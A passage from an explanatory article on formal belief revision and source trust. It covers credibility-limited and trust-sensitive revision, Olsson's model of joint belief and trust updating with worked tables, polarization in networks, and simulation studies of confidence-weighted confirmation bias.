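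Hansson and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when they tested the other AGM postulates. Someone with no opinion on whether Australia has living trees of a species from the time of the dinosaurs hears that it has both such a tree and a living dinosaur. Subexpansion, a supplementary AGM postulate, would require this person to believe in the tree. But under relative success they can accept the report only as a whole, so they would have to believe in the dinosaur too. Hansson and colleagues therefore restricted subexpansion to cases where the agent finds the first claim credible.

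Fermé and Hansson had already proposed another solution in 1999, called selective revision. The agent first passes the input through a function $f$ that can weaken it, and then revises normally by what is left:

$$K \circ \alpha = K * f(\alpha)$$

For the bakery agent, $f$ could turn "shut, and the baker has won" into "shut", which moves the agent to world 2. The same $f$ could turn "the baker has won" into a trivial truth such as "the baker either has or hasn't won", which leaves the agent in world 1. The definition doesn't specify how the agent should choose $f$.

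### Doubt without acceptance

An agent might also hear about the lottery and stop being sure, without believing the news. Garapa, in *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, adds a lower level of credibility for this. If an input is on the lower level, the agent doesn't adopt it but gives up its belief in the opposite. Formally, it keeps only the beliefs that it would hold both before and after an ordinary revision:

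$$K \circ \alpha = K \cap (K * \alpha)$$

The agent adds the most plausible worlds where the input is true to those it already considers possible. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) builds this operation from ranked worlds. Suppose worlds 1 and 2 are fully credible, world 3 is on the lower level and world 4 is not credible. After hearing that the baker has won, the agent considers worlds 1 and 3 possible. It still believes the bakery is open but has no opinion on the lottery. If it later learns that the baker didn't win, it returns to world 1 and recovers all its original beliefs.

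The table gives the worlds that each agent considers possible after each input.

| Input | AGM | Credibility-limited | Selective | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bakery is shut" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "The baker has won" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| "Shut, and the baker has won" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two-level revision is a little like a soft gate with only three settings, but it doesn't add up evidence. Suppose a second neighbour also says that the baker has won. The claim no longer contradicts anything the agent believes, so under the vacuity postulate the agent must accept it. Garapa also considers a weaker form of vacuity, under which the claim can stay on the lower level and the agent can remain undecided however many neighbours repeat it. Neither version depends on how reliable the neighbours are or whether they copied each other.

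### Trusting a source only on what it can tell apart

So far the agent has judged a claim by its content and ignored its source. Garapa, Fermé and Reis distinguish between the two in their work on databases. A Spaniard who hears that Madrid's average temperature last summer was −32°C will reject the figure whoever supplied it. Trust depends on the source, so an agent may believe a claim from one person and reject the same claim from another.

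*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) and *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) model trust as a view about which possible worlds a source can tell apart. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to distinguish worlds where she is ill from worlds where she is well, but not worlds that differ only in whether the jewel is real. She therefore comes to believe that she is ill but still believes that the jewel is a diamond.

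The agent first groups together the worlds that the source cannot tell apart. When a report arrives, the agent expands it to cover every group that contains a world where the report is true, then revises by the expanded report. Suppose the neighbour can see the bakery's shutters but knows nothing about the baker's finances. The groups are worlds 1 and 3 (open) and worlds 2 and 4 (shut). "Shut, and the baker has won" is true only in world 4, but the neighbour can't tell world 4 from world 2, so the agent treats the report as "world 2 or world 4". World 2 is more plausible, so the agent concludes that the bakery is shut.

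Trust-sensitive revision is a special case of selective revision in which $f$ comes from the agent's trust in the source. The agent keeps the part of the report that falls within the source's expertise. Grouping worlds makes trust all-or-nothing, so it cannot settle a dispute between two sources whom the agent trusts on the same question. Hunter therefore replaces the groups with distances between worlds. A larger distance means that the agent trusts the source more to tell the two worlds apart, so the agent can side with the more trusted source.

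Booth and Hunter point out that the groups represent the agent's opinion of the source, which may be wrong. They also show that a source that knows how the agent will interpret its reports can sometimes gain by misleading the agent.

### When more detail makes a claim easier to believe

*Context-Based Belief Revision* (Schwind, 2025) argues that strict improvement is too strict as a rule about inputs, even though anyone who believes a sentence should also believe what follows from it. Suppose Alice believes that her colleague Bob had lunch in the cafeteria yesterday. Someone tells her that he had lunch with the prime minister, and she refuses to believe it. She would have believed the whole story if the same person had added that the prime minister was visiting the institute. But the longer claim implies the shorter one, so under strict improvement a credibility-limited agent that accepts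 the longer claim must also accept the shorter one on its own.

The bare statement "something you believe is wrong" causes more trouble, because it follows from every input that contradicts the agent's beliefs. A credibility-limited agent that refuses this statement must therefore refuse all contrary information, however detailed. If it accepts the statement, it may draw a conclusion that the statement doesn't justify. For example, the bakery agent with credible worlds 1 and 2 would conclude that the bakery is shut, because world 2 is the only credible alternative.

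Schwind's context-based revision drops the strict improvement requirement, so an agent can accept some inputs only when they include enough supporting detail and reject vaguer versions of them. Schwind replaces the requirement with two weaker conditions on how credibility changes when an input becomes more or less specific. Restoring strict improvement gives exactly the credibility-limited agents of Booth and colleagues.

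Alice can find the longer story more credible than the shorter one without violating probability theory. Given the same evidence, two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone, but she is responding to different reports. Suppose that before hearing either report, she gives odds of 1 to 1,000 to the lunch and 1 to 2,000 to the lunch and the visit together. She might be 100 times more likely to hear the short report if it is true than if it is false. For the long report, that ratio might be 10,000, because few people would invent a visit that she could easily check. After the short report, her credence in the lunch would be 0.09. After the long one, her credence in the whole story would be 0.83. In this example, a report's credibility depends on how it arose as well as on what it states.

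A credibility-limited agent could also reach this result in two steps. The worlds it considers credible may change when its beliefs change, so it could accept the visit first and then find the lunch credible.

### Coherent refusals can still be wrong

All these theories constrain how an agent's refusals fit together, but they barely limit what it refuses. In the theorem of Booth and colleagues, the credible worlds only have to include those that fit the agent's current beliefs. An agent can therefore satisfy all six postulates while treating every other world as incredible and refusing every input that contradicts its beliefs.

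Unlike the dogmatist, a second agent also counts world 2 as credible. If the bakery is shut on 80 of 100 mornings when the neighbour says it is, the dogmatist is wrong about the bakery on 80 of those mornings and the second agent on 20. If the neighbour were a prankster and the bakery were shut on only 20 of those mornings, the dogmatist would be wrong on 20 and the second agent on 80. Both agents are equally coherent in either case, so judging which has the better rule for accepting new information requires knowing the neighbour's record.

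If an agent does not count the actual world as credible, no single input can give it fully correct beliefs, even if the input is a true and complete description of the world. After any revision it considers only credible worlds possible, so it must believe something false. Suppose the baker really has won and closed the bakery. A credibility-limited agent that hears both facts refuses them and stays wrong about both, while the selective agent correctly believes that the bakery has closed.

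Vacuity can also make an agent accept too much, because an agent with no opinion on a question must accept any answer it hears. It then rules out the other answers entirely, whereas a Bayesian who doubted the source would keep some credence in them. Schwind suggests that future research explore weakening vacuity.

The theories also assume that the agent's beliefs are consistent to begin with, which may not hold for a program that has collected notes from many places. According to *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024), no credibility-limited revision exists in a framework that allows inconsistent beliefs.

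### Credibility from a track record

Credibility could come from experience instead of being fixed in advance. Hansson and colleagues take the set of credible sentences as given, and Hunter's 2014 paper does not address how trust develops. In later work, Hunter and Tadey (2022) let an agent trust a source to different degrees on different topics, depending on how often the source's past reports on each topic were accurate. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* describes software they went on to build, which updates trust and then revises beliefs.

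In *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief*, Hunter gives each source a whole-number score, and the agent trusts sources with a score of 0 or less. When the agent observes something, it lowers a source's score by a fixed amount $s$ for each past report that is consistent with the observation and raises it by a fixed amount $w$ for each one that conflicts with it. The agent then revises its beliefs using the past reports of the sources it now trusts.

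In Hunter's example, an investigator at a crime scene trusts Juan but not Alma. Alma reports that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan denies both, and the investigator believes him. Then the investigator finds a crowbar. Suppose Juan's score started at 0, Alma's started at 1, and both $s$ and $w$ are 1. Juan's score becomes 1 and Alma's becomes 0, so the investigator now trusts Alma and also accepts her earlier claim that someone forced the door.

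The two constants imply a standard of reliability. If observation eventually checks every report, a source that is right with probability $p$ sees its score change on average by $(1-p)w - ps$ per report. It becomes trusted in the long run only if

$$p > \frac{w}{s+w}.$$

If $s$ and $w$ are equal, a source only has to be right more than half the time. The 90% agent should switch on a single report only if the source is more reliable than the agent, so it would need to make $w$ nine times as large as $s$. Hunter's postulates allow any positive values, and he notes that one conflict could outweigh a million agreements.

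The scoring rule also gives a report credit for being consistent with what the agent observes, even if the observation doesn't test it. Sources can therefore gain trust by avoiding claims that the agent's observations could contradict. For example, someone who talked only about the weather would gain trust every time the investigator found another clue.

Hunter's model scores the reporting agents, so the scores don't measure how often the investigator was wrong to refuse a report. The scores also depend on observations that the investigator accepts without question. An agent that cannot make such observations can check a source only against its own beliefs.

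## Can an agent judge a source by what it already believes?

If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you will probably trust the stranger less afterwards, without measuring the earth, because the claim contradicts what you already believe. An agent that does this uses its confidence in an answer to decide how far to trust a source, and then uses that trust to decide how far to change the answer. This circular reasoning can seriously mislead the agent, although how much depends on what the agent remembers about the source.

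### Outcomes and beliefs as yardsticks

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways to estimate a source's reliability. With outcome-based trust, the agent waits until it knows the truth and counts how often the source was right. With belief-based trust, the agent updates its trust as each report arrives, raising it if the report fits what the agent already believes and lowering it if not.

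Medical tests are the standard example of the first method. The maker of a new pregnancy test tries it on many women, later learns which of them were pregnant, and counts the correct and incorrect results. Hunter's scores for Juan and Alma also worked this way.

An agent can store this kind of trust as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over every possible reliability from 0 to 1. Its two parameters behave like counts of right and wrong reports, and its average is the count of right reports divided by the total. Beta(2,1) has an average of 2/3, so it suits an agent that mildly trusts a source it knows nothing about. If the agent then checks ten reports and eight are right, its trust becomes Beta(10,3), with an average of about 0.77.

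Outcome-based trust assumes that the agent learns the outcome. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a belly and later a baby, so the agent may still have to decide whether to trust the evidence of the outcome. For most practical purposes, the baby is sufficient evidence. A bigger difficulty is that the agent will never see an outcome for many questions. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of a trial witness, whom the jury hears only once, about a one-time event.

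People do seem to judge sources by what they already believe. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants short claims from named sources. For example, the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, and they gave less weight to claims from sources they trusted less.

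### Olsson's two equations

The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this habit into a model, which von Sydow and colleagues summarize in two equations. The agent has a credence $c$ in a claim and a trust distribution $\tau(x)$ over the possible reliabilities $x$ of the source. Write $\bar\tau$ for the average of that distribution. When the source reports that the claim is true, the agent updates its odds by Bayes' rule, treating the average as the source's reliability:

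$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{\bar\tau}{1-\bar\tau}$$

At the same time it updates its trust:

$$\tau_{\text{new}}(x) = \tau(x) \times \frac{c\,x + (1-c)(1-x)}{c\,\bar\tau + (1-c)(1-\bar\tau)}$$

The numerator of the fraction in the second equation is the probability that a source of reliability $x$ would make this report, given the agent's current credence. If the agent believes the claim, it expects reliable sources to be more likely than unreliable ones to make the report, so its trust shifts towards high values of $x$. If the source denies the claim, the agent swaps $\bar\tau$ and $1-\bar\tau$ in the first equation, and $c$ and $1-c$ in the second.

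In this model, a source's reliability can fall below one half, meaning it is wrong more often than right. Such a source is anti-reliable, and a sensible agent takes its "no" as evidence for "yes".

### Five contradictions from one source

In this example, the 90% agent from the earlier example doesn't know how reliable the source is and starts with Beta(2,1) trust. The source then contradicts it five times in a row on the same question. The table compares Olsson's agent, which updates belief and trust separately, with an exact Bayesian agent, which updates them jointly. The figures are derived from the equations, not taken from a published simulation.

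| Contrary reports | Separate: credence | Separate: expected trust | Joint: credence | Joint: expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The separate agent's credence falls twice and then starts to rise. By the third report its expected trust in the source is below one half, so it treats each contradiction as support for its answer. After five contradictions it is more confident than when it started.

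The joint agent considers every combination of answer and reliability at once. If its answer is right, the source was wrong $n$ times, and if its answer is wrong, the source was right $n$ times. With the Beta(2,1) density, which is $2x$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,2x\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^n\,2x\,dx} = \frac{2/\big((n+1)(n+2)\big)}{2/(n+2)} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The odds are therefore $9/(n+1)$. They reach 1 at the eighth contrary report, and the agent gives up its answer at the ninth.

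### Why the separate agent locks in

Both agents agree after the first report, so the problem is what they remember. At that point, the agent should have two estimates of the source's reliability: 0.50 if the agent's answer is right, which means the source made a mistake, and 0.75 if the agent's answer is wrong, which means the source was correct. The separate agent averages the two, weighted by its credence, and stores only the result, 0.55.

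When the second contradiction arrives, the joint agent's expected reliability for the source is 0.50 if the agent's answer is right and 0.75 if it is wrong. A contradiction therefore has a probability of 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and the odds that the answer is right fall from 4.5 to 3. The separate agent uses a reliability of 0.55 in both cases, so its ratio is 0.45/0.55 and its odds fall only to 3.75. By the third report, it uses 0.47 in both cases, and the ratio is above 1.

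If an agent stores its belief and its trust in a source as if they were independent, it loses the information that the source can be bad only if the agent was right. The agent's confidence lowers its trust in the source, and the lower trust then makes the source less able to change that confidence. This also counts the prior twice, but more slowly.

The order of reports also affects the separate agent's result. One agreeing and one contrary report from the same source should cancel, and the joint agent does return to 0.90. The separate agent ends at 0.87 if the agreeing report comes first and at 0.84 if the contrary report comes first.

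Starting confidence determines whether an agent locks in to its own answer or to the source's. Suppose a second agent has the same Beta(2,1) trust but is only 70% sure of its answer. Under separate updating, it gives up that answer at the second contrary report, begins to see the source as trustworthy, and has a credence of 0.13 in its original answer after the fifth. The first agent's credence after the same reports is 0.92. Under joint updating, the first agent would end at 0.60 and the second at 0.28.

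Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues trace several kinds of human confirmation bias to this independence assumption (*Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, 2024). In their example, Alice has no view on vaccine safety until her new neighbour Bob starts telling her every week that vaccines are dangerous. His first remark makes her slightly wary. His second fits her new wariness, so she trusts him more, and eventually she dismisses a news report that vaccines are safe. Under Olsson's equations, with Beta(2,1) trust, five such remarks raise an undecided agent's belief in the claim to 0.99, compared with 0.86 under joint updating. Even 0.86 is too high if Bob is only repeating himself, because joint updating treats each remark as a fresh attempt to find the truth.

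### What exact inference can and cannot do

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, argue that a real agent cannot foresee every report a source might make, so to update jointly it would have to remember them all and recompute from its original priors each time. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that the agent could instead carry forward a joint distribution over belief and reliability. For one claim and one source, this takes little computation. The agent stores its credence and two trust distributions, one in case its answer is right and one in case it is wrong, and each new report changes a single count in each distribution. But if a source comments on 20 yes-or-no claims, there are over a million combinations of answers, and the agent needs a separate trust distribution for each. Pilgrim and colleagues think this burden is why people fall back on treating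 belief and reliability as independent.

The joint agent has a more basic limitation, which the run of unbroken contradictions hides. Suppose the source agrees with the agent $m$ times and contradicts it $k$ times on the same question. The same calculation gives

$$\text{odds after} = 9 \times \frac{m+1}{k+1}.$$

If the agent is wrong and the source is right 80% of the time, about 80 of the first 100 reports will contradict the agent. Its odds are then 9 × 21/81, which gives a credence of 0.70. With more reports, its credence settles at 0.69, the same value the 90% agent reached earlier after one report from a source it knew to be 80% reliable. The agent has learned from the reports that the source is right either 80% or 20% of the time. The reports can't show which, so the agent has only its initial view that 80% was four times as likely as 20%. If it had started with Beta(1,1), which makes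 all reliabilities equally likely, no number of reports would have changed its credence.

Merdes and colleagues argue that, in general, the prior for reliability does not lose its influence as evidence accumulates, whereas a prior for a hypothesis normally does. They conclude that the joint model doesn't really learn how far to trust its sources. The example partly supports this conclusion. The agent learns a lot about the source, but that knowledge is of little use for answering this question.

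Evidence from elsewhere can break the deadlock. If the agent also heard many reports from a second, independent source of the same quality, its credence would move to 0.36. Checking the first source's reports on other questions against the outcomes helps even more. If the agent had first checked ten of these reports and found eight right, its trust in the source would be Beta(10,3). Joint updating would then bring its credence to just under 0.50 after two contrary reports and to 0.29 after three.

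### A model without liars

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a rival model in 2003, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer. A reliable source says "yes" exactly when the claim is true. A randomizer says "yes" with a fixed probability $a$, usually one half, whether or not the claim is true. The agent has a single probability $r$ that the source is reliable, so when $a$ is one half, it expects a correct report with probability $r + (1-r)/2$. The model has no liars, so a report that contradicts the agent's belief can never strengthen that belief.

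Setting $r$ to 1/3 gives an expected accuracy of 2/3, which matches the earlier example. The confidence of an agent that updates belief and trust separately then falls from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.79 and 0.78, and levels off at about 0.77, because the agent comes to treat the source as no better than a coin toss and stops responding to its reports. Its confidence never rises above the starting value, so the reversal in Olsson's model requires both storing belief and trust separately and allowing for anti-reliable sources.

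Joint updating again does better against consistent contradiction. Five contrary reports in a row would be surprising from a coin, so the credence falls to 0.82, 0.75, 0.64, 0.50 and 0.35. But joint updating handles inconsistent sources badly. As Merdes and colleagues note, a source that gives different answers to the same question cannot be perfectly reliable, so the agent must conclude that it is a randomizer. After "no, yes, no", the 90% agent is back at 0.90 and will ignore anything else this source says. A real source that is right 80% of the time will usually contradict itself within a few reports.

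### The simulations

In 2018, Hahn and her co-authors tested how well belief-based trust works on average. Merdes and colleagues describe the study's design and add the Bovens-Hartmann model to it. A simulated agent received ten reports from one source on whether a claim was true. The source's actual reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, as did the base rate, the share of cases in which the claim was true. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times and scored the agent's final credence by its squared distance from the truth.

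They compared the following agents:

- The trust updaters started with an expected trust of about 2/3 and updated belief and trust separately after each report.
- The fixed-trust agent assumed a reliability of 0.66 throughout.
- The optimal agent knew the source's actual reliability.

When all the agents started undecided, those that updated their trust in the source did about as well as the one with fixed trust. Von Sydow and colleagues later wrote that, in these results, Olsson's agent did slightly worse when the source's accuracy was well above chance.

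An undecided agent with fixed trust above one half always sides with the majority of the ten reports, which is the best answer available whenever the source is right more than half the time. Knowing the source's exact reliability would only tell the agent how confident to be. This makes it less surprising that fixed trust did so well. Hahn and colleagues (2024) also note that an agent that misjudges the strength of its evidence still converges on the truth, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent and the agent is right about which side each one supports.

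No agent except the optimal one could handle an anti-reliable source. A source that is always wrong is as consistent as one that is always right, and an agent that begins with mild trust comes to trust either one more. Starting from neutral trust doesn't help, because an Olsson agent with an expected trust of one half gives every report a likelihood ratio of 1.

The researchers then started the agents from the true base rate instead of 0.5, which gave the agents some independent knowledge to test the source against. When the base rate was close to 0 or 1, the expected trust of Olsson's agent came near the source's actual reliability after ten reports. This agent also did noticeably better than the others against anti-reliable sources, though large errors remained. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) reports that the strategy can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background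 knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically under less favourable conditions.

Accurate background knowledge also hurt the performance of Olsson's agent when base rates were extreme and the source was highly reliable. The agent did worse than the fixed-trust agent, and worse than it had done without knowing the base rate. According to Merdes and colleagues, its expectations were so strong that it almost ignored the reports.

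Suppose the 90% agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the source is never wrong. The agent starts with the wrong answer on one question in ten. On those questions the source contradicts it every time, and separate updating makes it more confident in its wrong answer. With fixed trust of 2/3, it would have changed its answer at the fourth contrary report and been right on every question. An undecided agent would have followed the source from the first report. If the agent is right only 60% of the time when it is 90% confident, it keeps its wrong answer on four questions in ten, and the source cannot correct any of them.

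### Networks and polarization

Olsson designed his model for groups, in which agents also hear from each other. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 initially undecided agents investigating a true claim. At each of 50 steps, each agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world. Once an agent was more than 80% sure either way, it could also tell its neighbours what it believed. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated.

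With reliable evidence, communication sped up learning. The trust updaters in the network moved towards the truth faster than the fixed-trust agents at first, but the fixed-trust agents later overtook them, visibly so when the evidence was right 66% of the time. In some runs, the trust updaters split into two lasting camps, which does not show in the averages. Each camp regarded the other as anti-reliable, so every message from the other side strengthened its own view. Von Sydow and colleagues argue, though they did not simulate it, that an isolated agent with fixed trust would do best in the very long run because it has no feedback loop to get caught in.

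The 2024 study varied network size from 30 to 90 agents. It counted a group as polarized if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure of the claim and at least one was more than 99.9% sure of its negation. Trust updating and communication each produced polarization without the other, and together they could produce more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarization also increased with network size. Accuracy differed little between the two trust strategies.

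Hahn and colleagues infer that group size alone was not responsible, because the fixed-trust shadow agents never polarized in groups of any size. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the shadow agents had almost no chance of becoming extreme. Each received only about five reports in a whole run, and a fixed-trust agent needs 11 more reports on one side than on the other to pass 99.9%. A second measure, the widest gap in credence between groups of agents, showed the same pattern and is better support, since adding agents would normally tend to fill gaps.

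### Can polarization be rational?

Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, reported that groups in his model move to more extreme positions, as real groups do. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* restates his conclusion that even ideally rational inquirers will polarize under realistic conditions. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) confirmed the effect across a broad range of circumstances.

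The simulations show that the agents polarize, but not that they are ideally rational. Merdes and colleagues call Olsson's sequential agent a naive Bayesian because it ignores the dependence between belief and trust. The two agents that ended at 0.92 and 0.13 diverged only because they ignored this dependence.

Exact Bayesians can still polarize for other reasons. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, study agents that update belief and reliability properly. They show that two such agents can diverge because they trust sources differently, but never solely because their prior beliefs about the claim differ. Suppose two agents are undecided, and one source says "yes" while another says "no". The first agent thinks the "yes" source is 80% reliable and the "no" source 60%, and the second agent thinks the opposite. The first moves to 0.73 and the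 second to 0.27, though both reasoned correctly. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that such agents may keep disagreeing even with an endless stream of shared evidence.

Dorst accepts much of this in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, but objects that it leaves out an important feature of real polarization, that people's beliefs often change in predictable directions. A Bayesian cannot predict which way its own opinion will move.

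When an agent misjudges how far to trust a source, its confidence can drift in a way that only someone with outside knowledge could predict. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models agents that only partly trust an accurate description of their evidence. In that model, the degree of trust determines the size of the resulting bias but not its form. As a simple example, suppose the 90% agent is well calibrated and the source is 80% reliable, but the agent treats it as only 2/3 reliable. The agent's confidence rises to 0.95 when the source agrees, which happens 74% of the time, and otherwise falls to 0.82. The average is 0.914, so someone who knows the source's record can predict that a single report will, on average, make the agent more confident. By the agent's own estimate, the source should agree only 63% of the time, which would keep its average confidence at exactly 0.90.

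## When does filtering evidence by confidence make beliefs more accurate?

An agent that discounts evidence against its current answer has a confirmation bias. The calculations so far suggest that such an agent will usually be less accurate than an unbiased one. In some simulations the biased agent was more accurate, usually because it had something that the unbiased agent lacked.

### Two samples and three agents

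Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, simulated agents that had to work out whether the state of the world was +1 or −1. Each agent received a first sample $X_{pre}$, chose an answer, received a second sample $X_{post}$, and could then change its answer. Each sample was the true state plus random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_{pre}$ for the first sample and $\sigma_{post}$ for the second.

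The agent answers +1 if the first sample is positive and −1 if it is negative. The logarithm of the odds on that answer, and the agent's confidence $c$ in it, are

$$LO_{pre} = \frac{2\,|X_{pre}|}{\sigma_{pre}^2}, \qquad c = \frac{e^{LO_{pre}}}{1+e^{LO_{pre}}}.$$

The second sample provides its own log-odds $LO_{post}$, which are positive if it supports the first answer and negative if it contradicts it. The agent adds them with a weight $\lambda$ and changes its answer if the total is negative:

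$$LO_{final} = LO_{pre} + \lambda\,LO_{post}$$

This $\lambda$ plays the same role as the exponent on the likelihood ratio in the soft gate described earlier. The three agents differ only in how they set $\lambda$. In the table, $k$ is the strength of the bias and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Weight if the second sample agrees | Weight if it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 1 |
| Confirmation-biased | 1 + k | 1 − k |
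| Confidence-weighted | 1 + k(2c − 1) | 1 − k(2c − 1) |

The confidence-weighted agent is unbiased when it is 50% sure, and its bias grows with its confidence. Rollwage and Fleming based this agent on earlier brain recordings, in which people processed new evidence fairly evenly after unsure decisions and selectively after confident ones. When $k$ is 1, an agent that is 90% sure gives contrary evidence a weight of 0.2. A contrary report from a source that is 80% accurate would lower its confidence to 87%, compared with 69% if it gave the report full weight.

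Rollwage and Fleming varied the strength of each sample, defined as 1 divided by its standard deviation, from 0.3 to 1.2. A single sample gives the right answer 62% of the time at the lowest strength and 88% at the highest. They ran 200,000 trials for each agent and each combination of strengths.

Plain confirmation bias reduced accuracy in every condition. Averaged over all evidence strengths, accuracy fell from 85% for the unbiased agent to about 77% at the strongest bias. At that setting the agent ignores contrary evidence and never changes its answer, so its accuracy is roughly what the first sample achieves alone. The loss was largest when the first sample was weak and the second was strong.

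The confidence-weighted agent did better than the plainly biased one in every setting and only slightly worse than the unbiased one. The agent is usually unsure when its first sample is weak, so it stays open to correction when it most needs correcting.

These scores count only final answers, so they aren't affected by extra weight on an agreeing sample, which can't change an answer in this task. The extra weight does make the agent overconfident. After an agreeing report from the 80% source, the 90% agent would be 99% sure when it should be 97% sure. Rollwage and Fleming expect the benefits of good self-knowledge to grow over longer sequences of evidence, which they didn't simulate, but the overconfidence could grow too. If the agent recalculated its weights at 99% confidence, it would give the next contrary report about 2% of its proper weight.

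### Metacognitive efficiency

In the simulations so far, the agent's confidence came from the same sample as its answer. People vary in how well they can judge their own answers, and Rollwage and Fleming wanted to know how much this matters. They measured this ability by metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′.

The quantity d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the agent's answers distinguish the two states of the world. Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1, the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. A ratio below 1 means the agent lost some of that evidence before rating its confidence, and a ratio above 1 means it used additional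 evidence in its ratings.

Dividing by d′ is meant to correct for task difficulty, which AUROC does not do. The ratio has critics, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared it with many alternatives and found none that clearly outperformed it.

To vary the ratio, Rollwage and Fleming gave the agent a separate sample, $X_{conf}$, from which it judged its first answer. For ratios of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, this sample was noisier than the first and had a correlation of 0.8 with it. For ratios of 1.1 to 1.4, it was as reliable as the first sample but only partly correlated with it, with correlations from 0.65 down to 0.1. They then compared groups of 100 agents at intermediate strengths (0.8 for the first sample and 0.5 for the second), with the bias at full strength:

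- Below a ratio of 1, the confidence-weighted agents did significantly worse than the unbiased ones.
- At a ratio of 1, there was no significant difference.
- Above 1, the confidence-weighted agents did significantly better.

The differences were around 2 to 3 percentage points. The tie at 1 is probably not exact, because no weighting can beat Bayes' rule on average when both agents have the same evidence. According to the equations, the unbiased agent is ahead by about half a point at these strengths.

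### Giving the unbiased agent the same information

Above a ratio of 1, the confidence-weighted agent benefits from the extra information in its confidence sample. If its first sample misleads it and its confidence sample points the other way, its confidence drops, so it gives more weight to the contrary evidence that arrives next. That weight rises above 1 if its confidence falls below 0.5.

Fleming and Daw (2017) developed the model behind this step in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. In their model, you judge your own answer with the same calculation you would use to judge someone else's, combining what you saw with which answer was chosen. An agent with only one sample can never have a confidence below 0.5, because otherwise it would have chosen the other answer.

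In Rollwage and Fleming's comparison, the unbiased agent used only $X_{pre}$ and $X_{post}$, while the confidence-weighted agent also used $X_{conf}$. The study did not include an unbiased agent with all three samples. Such an agent must do at least as well as the confidence-weighted one, since both would have the same evidence.

The size of its advantage can be calculated from the model. If the first and confidence samples both have strength $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, together they are as informative as one sample of strength $s\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. The table gives approximate accuracies at the intermediate strengths and a correlation of 0.1, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.4. These figures are calculated from the equations and do not appear in the study.

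| Agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unbiased, without the confidence sample | 83% |
| Confidence-weighted | 85% |
| Unbiased, starting from its revised confidence | 87% |
| Unbiased, with all three samples | 88% |

An agent that uses the extra sample properly gains more than 5 points, while the confidence-weighted agent gains about 2. The improvement therefore comes from the additional information, and the bias is an inefficient way to use it.

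Rollwage and Fleming could reply that real minds may be unable to pool all their information, because confidence may depend on information that the part of the brain making the decision cannot access. They note that ratios above 1 are common in human data. The agent in the third row of the table has this limitation. It receives only the confidence figure, treats it as its new starting credence, and adds the second sample at full weight. It still outperforms the agent that uses the same figure to weight the second sample.

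The result also depends on calibration. The simulated agents knew exactly how reliable and how correlated their samples were, so their confidence was a correct probability. In principle, meta-d′ measures only discrimination, so an agent could have a high ratio and still be badly overconfident. The inflated learner from the first section was 80% confident in each of four answers, but only one was right. The confidence-weighted rule would give contrary evidence about those answers a weight of 0.4, compared with 1.5 if the learner had a calibrated confidence of 25%.

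### Rejecting data that make beliefs less coherent

An agent without an explicit estimate of its accuracy can still filter evidence by how well it fits with everything else. Physicists did something like this in 2011, when they rightly doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light despite its very high statistical significance. Justin and Trpin use this example in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering* to motivate a simulation of when such a filter helps.

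The agents' world has four yes-or-no variables: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. Clouds make rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The agents know which variables influence which, but have to learn the probabilities. At each of 50 steps, an agent draws 100 observations of the world and fits its probabilities to them.

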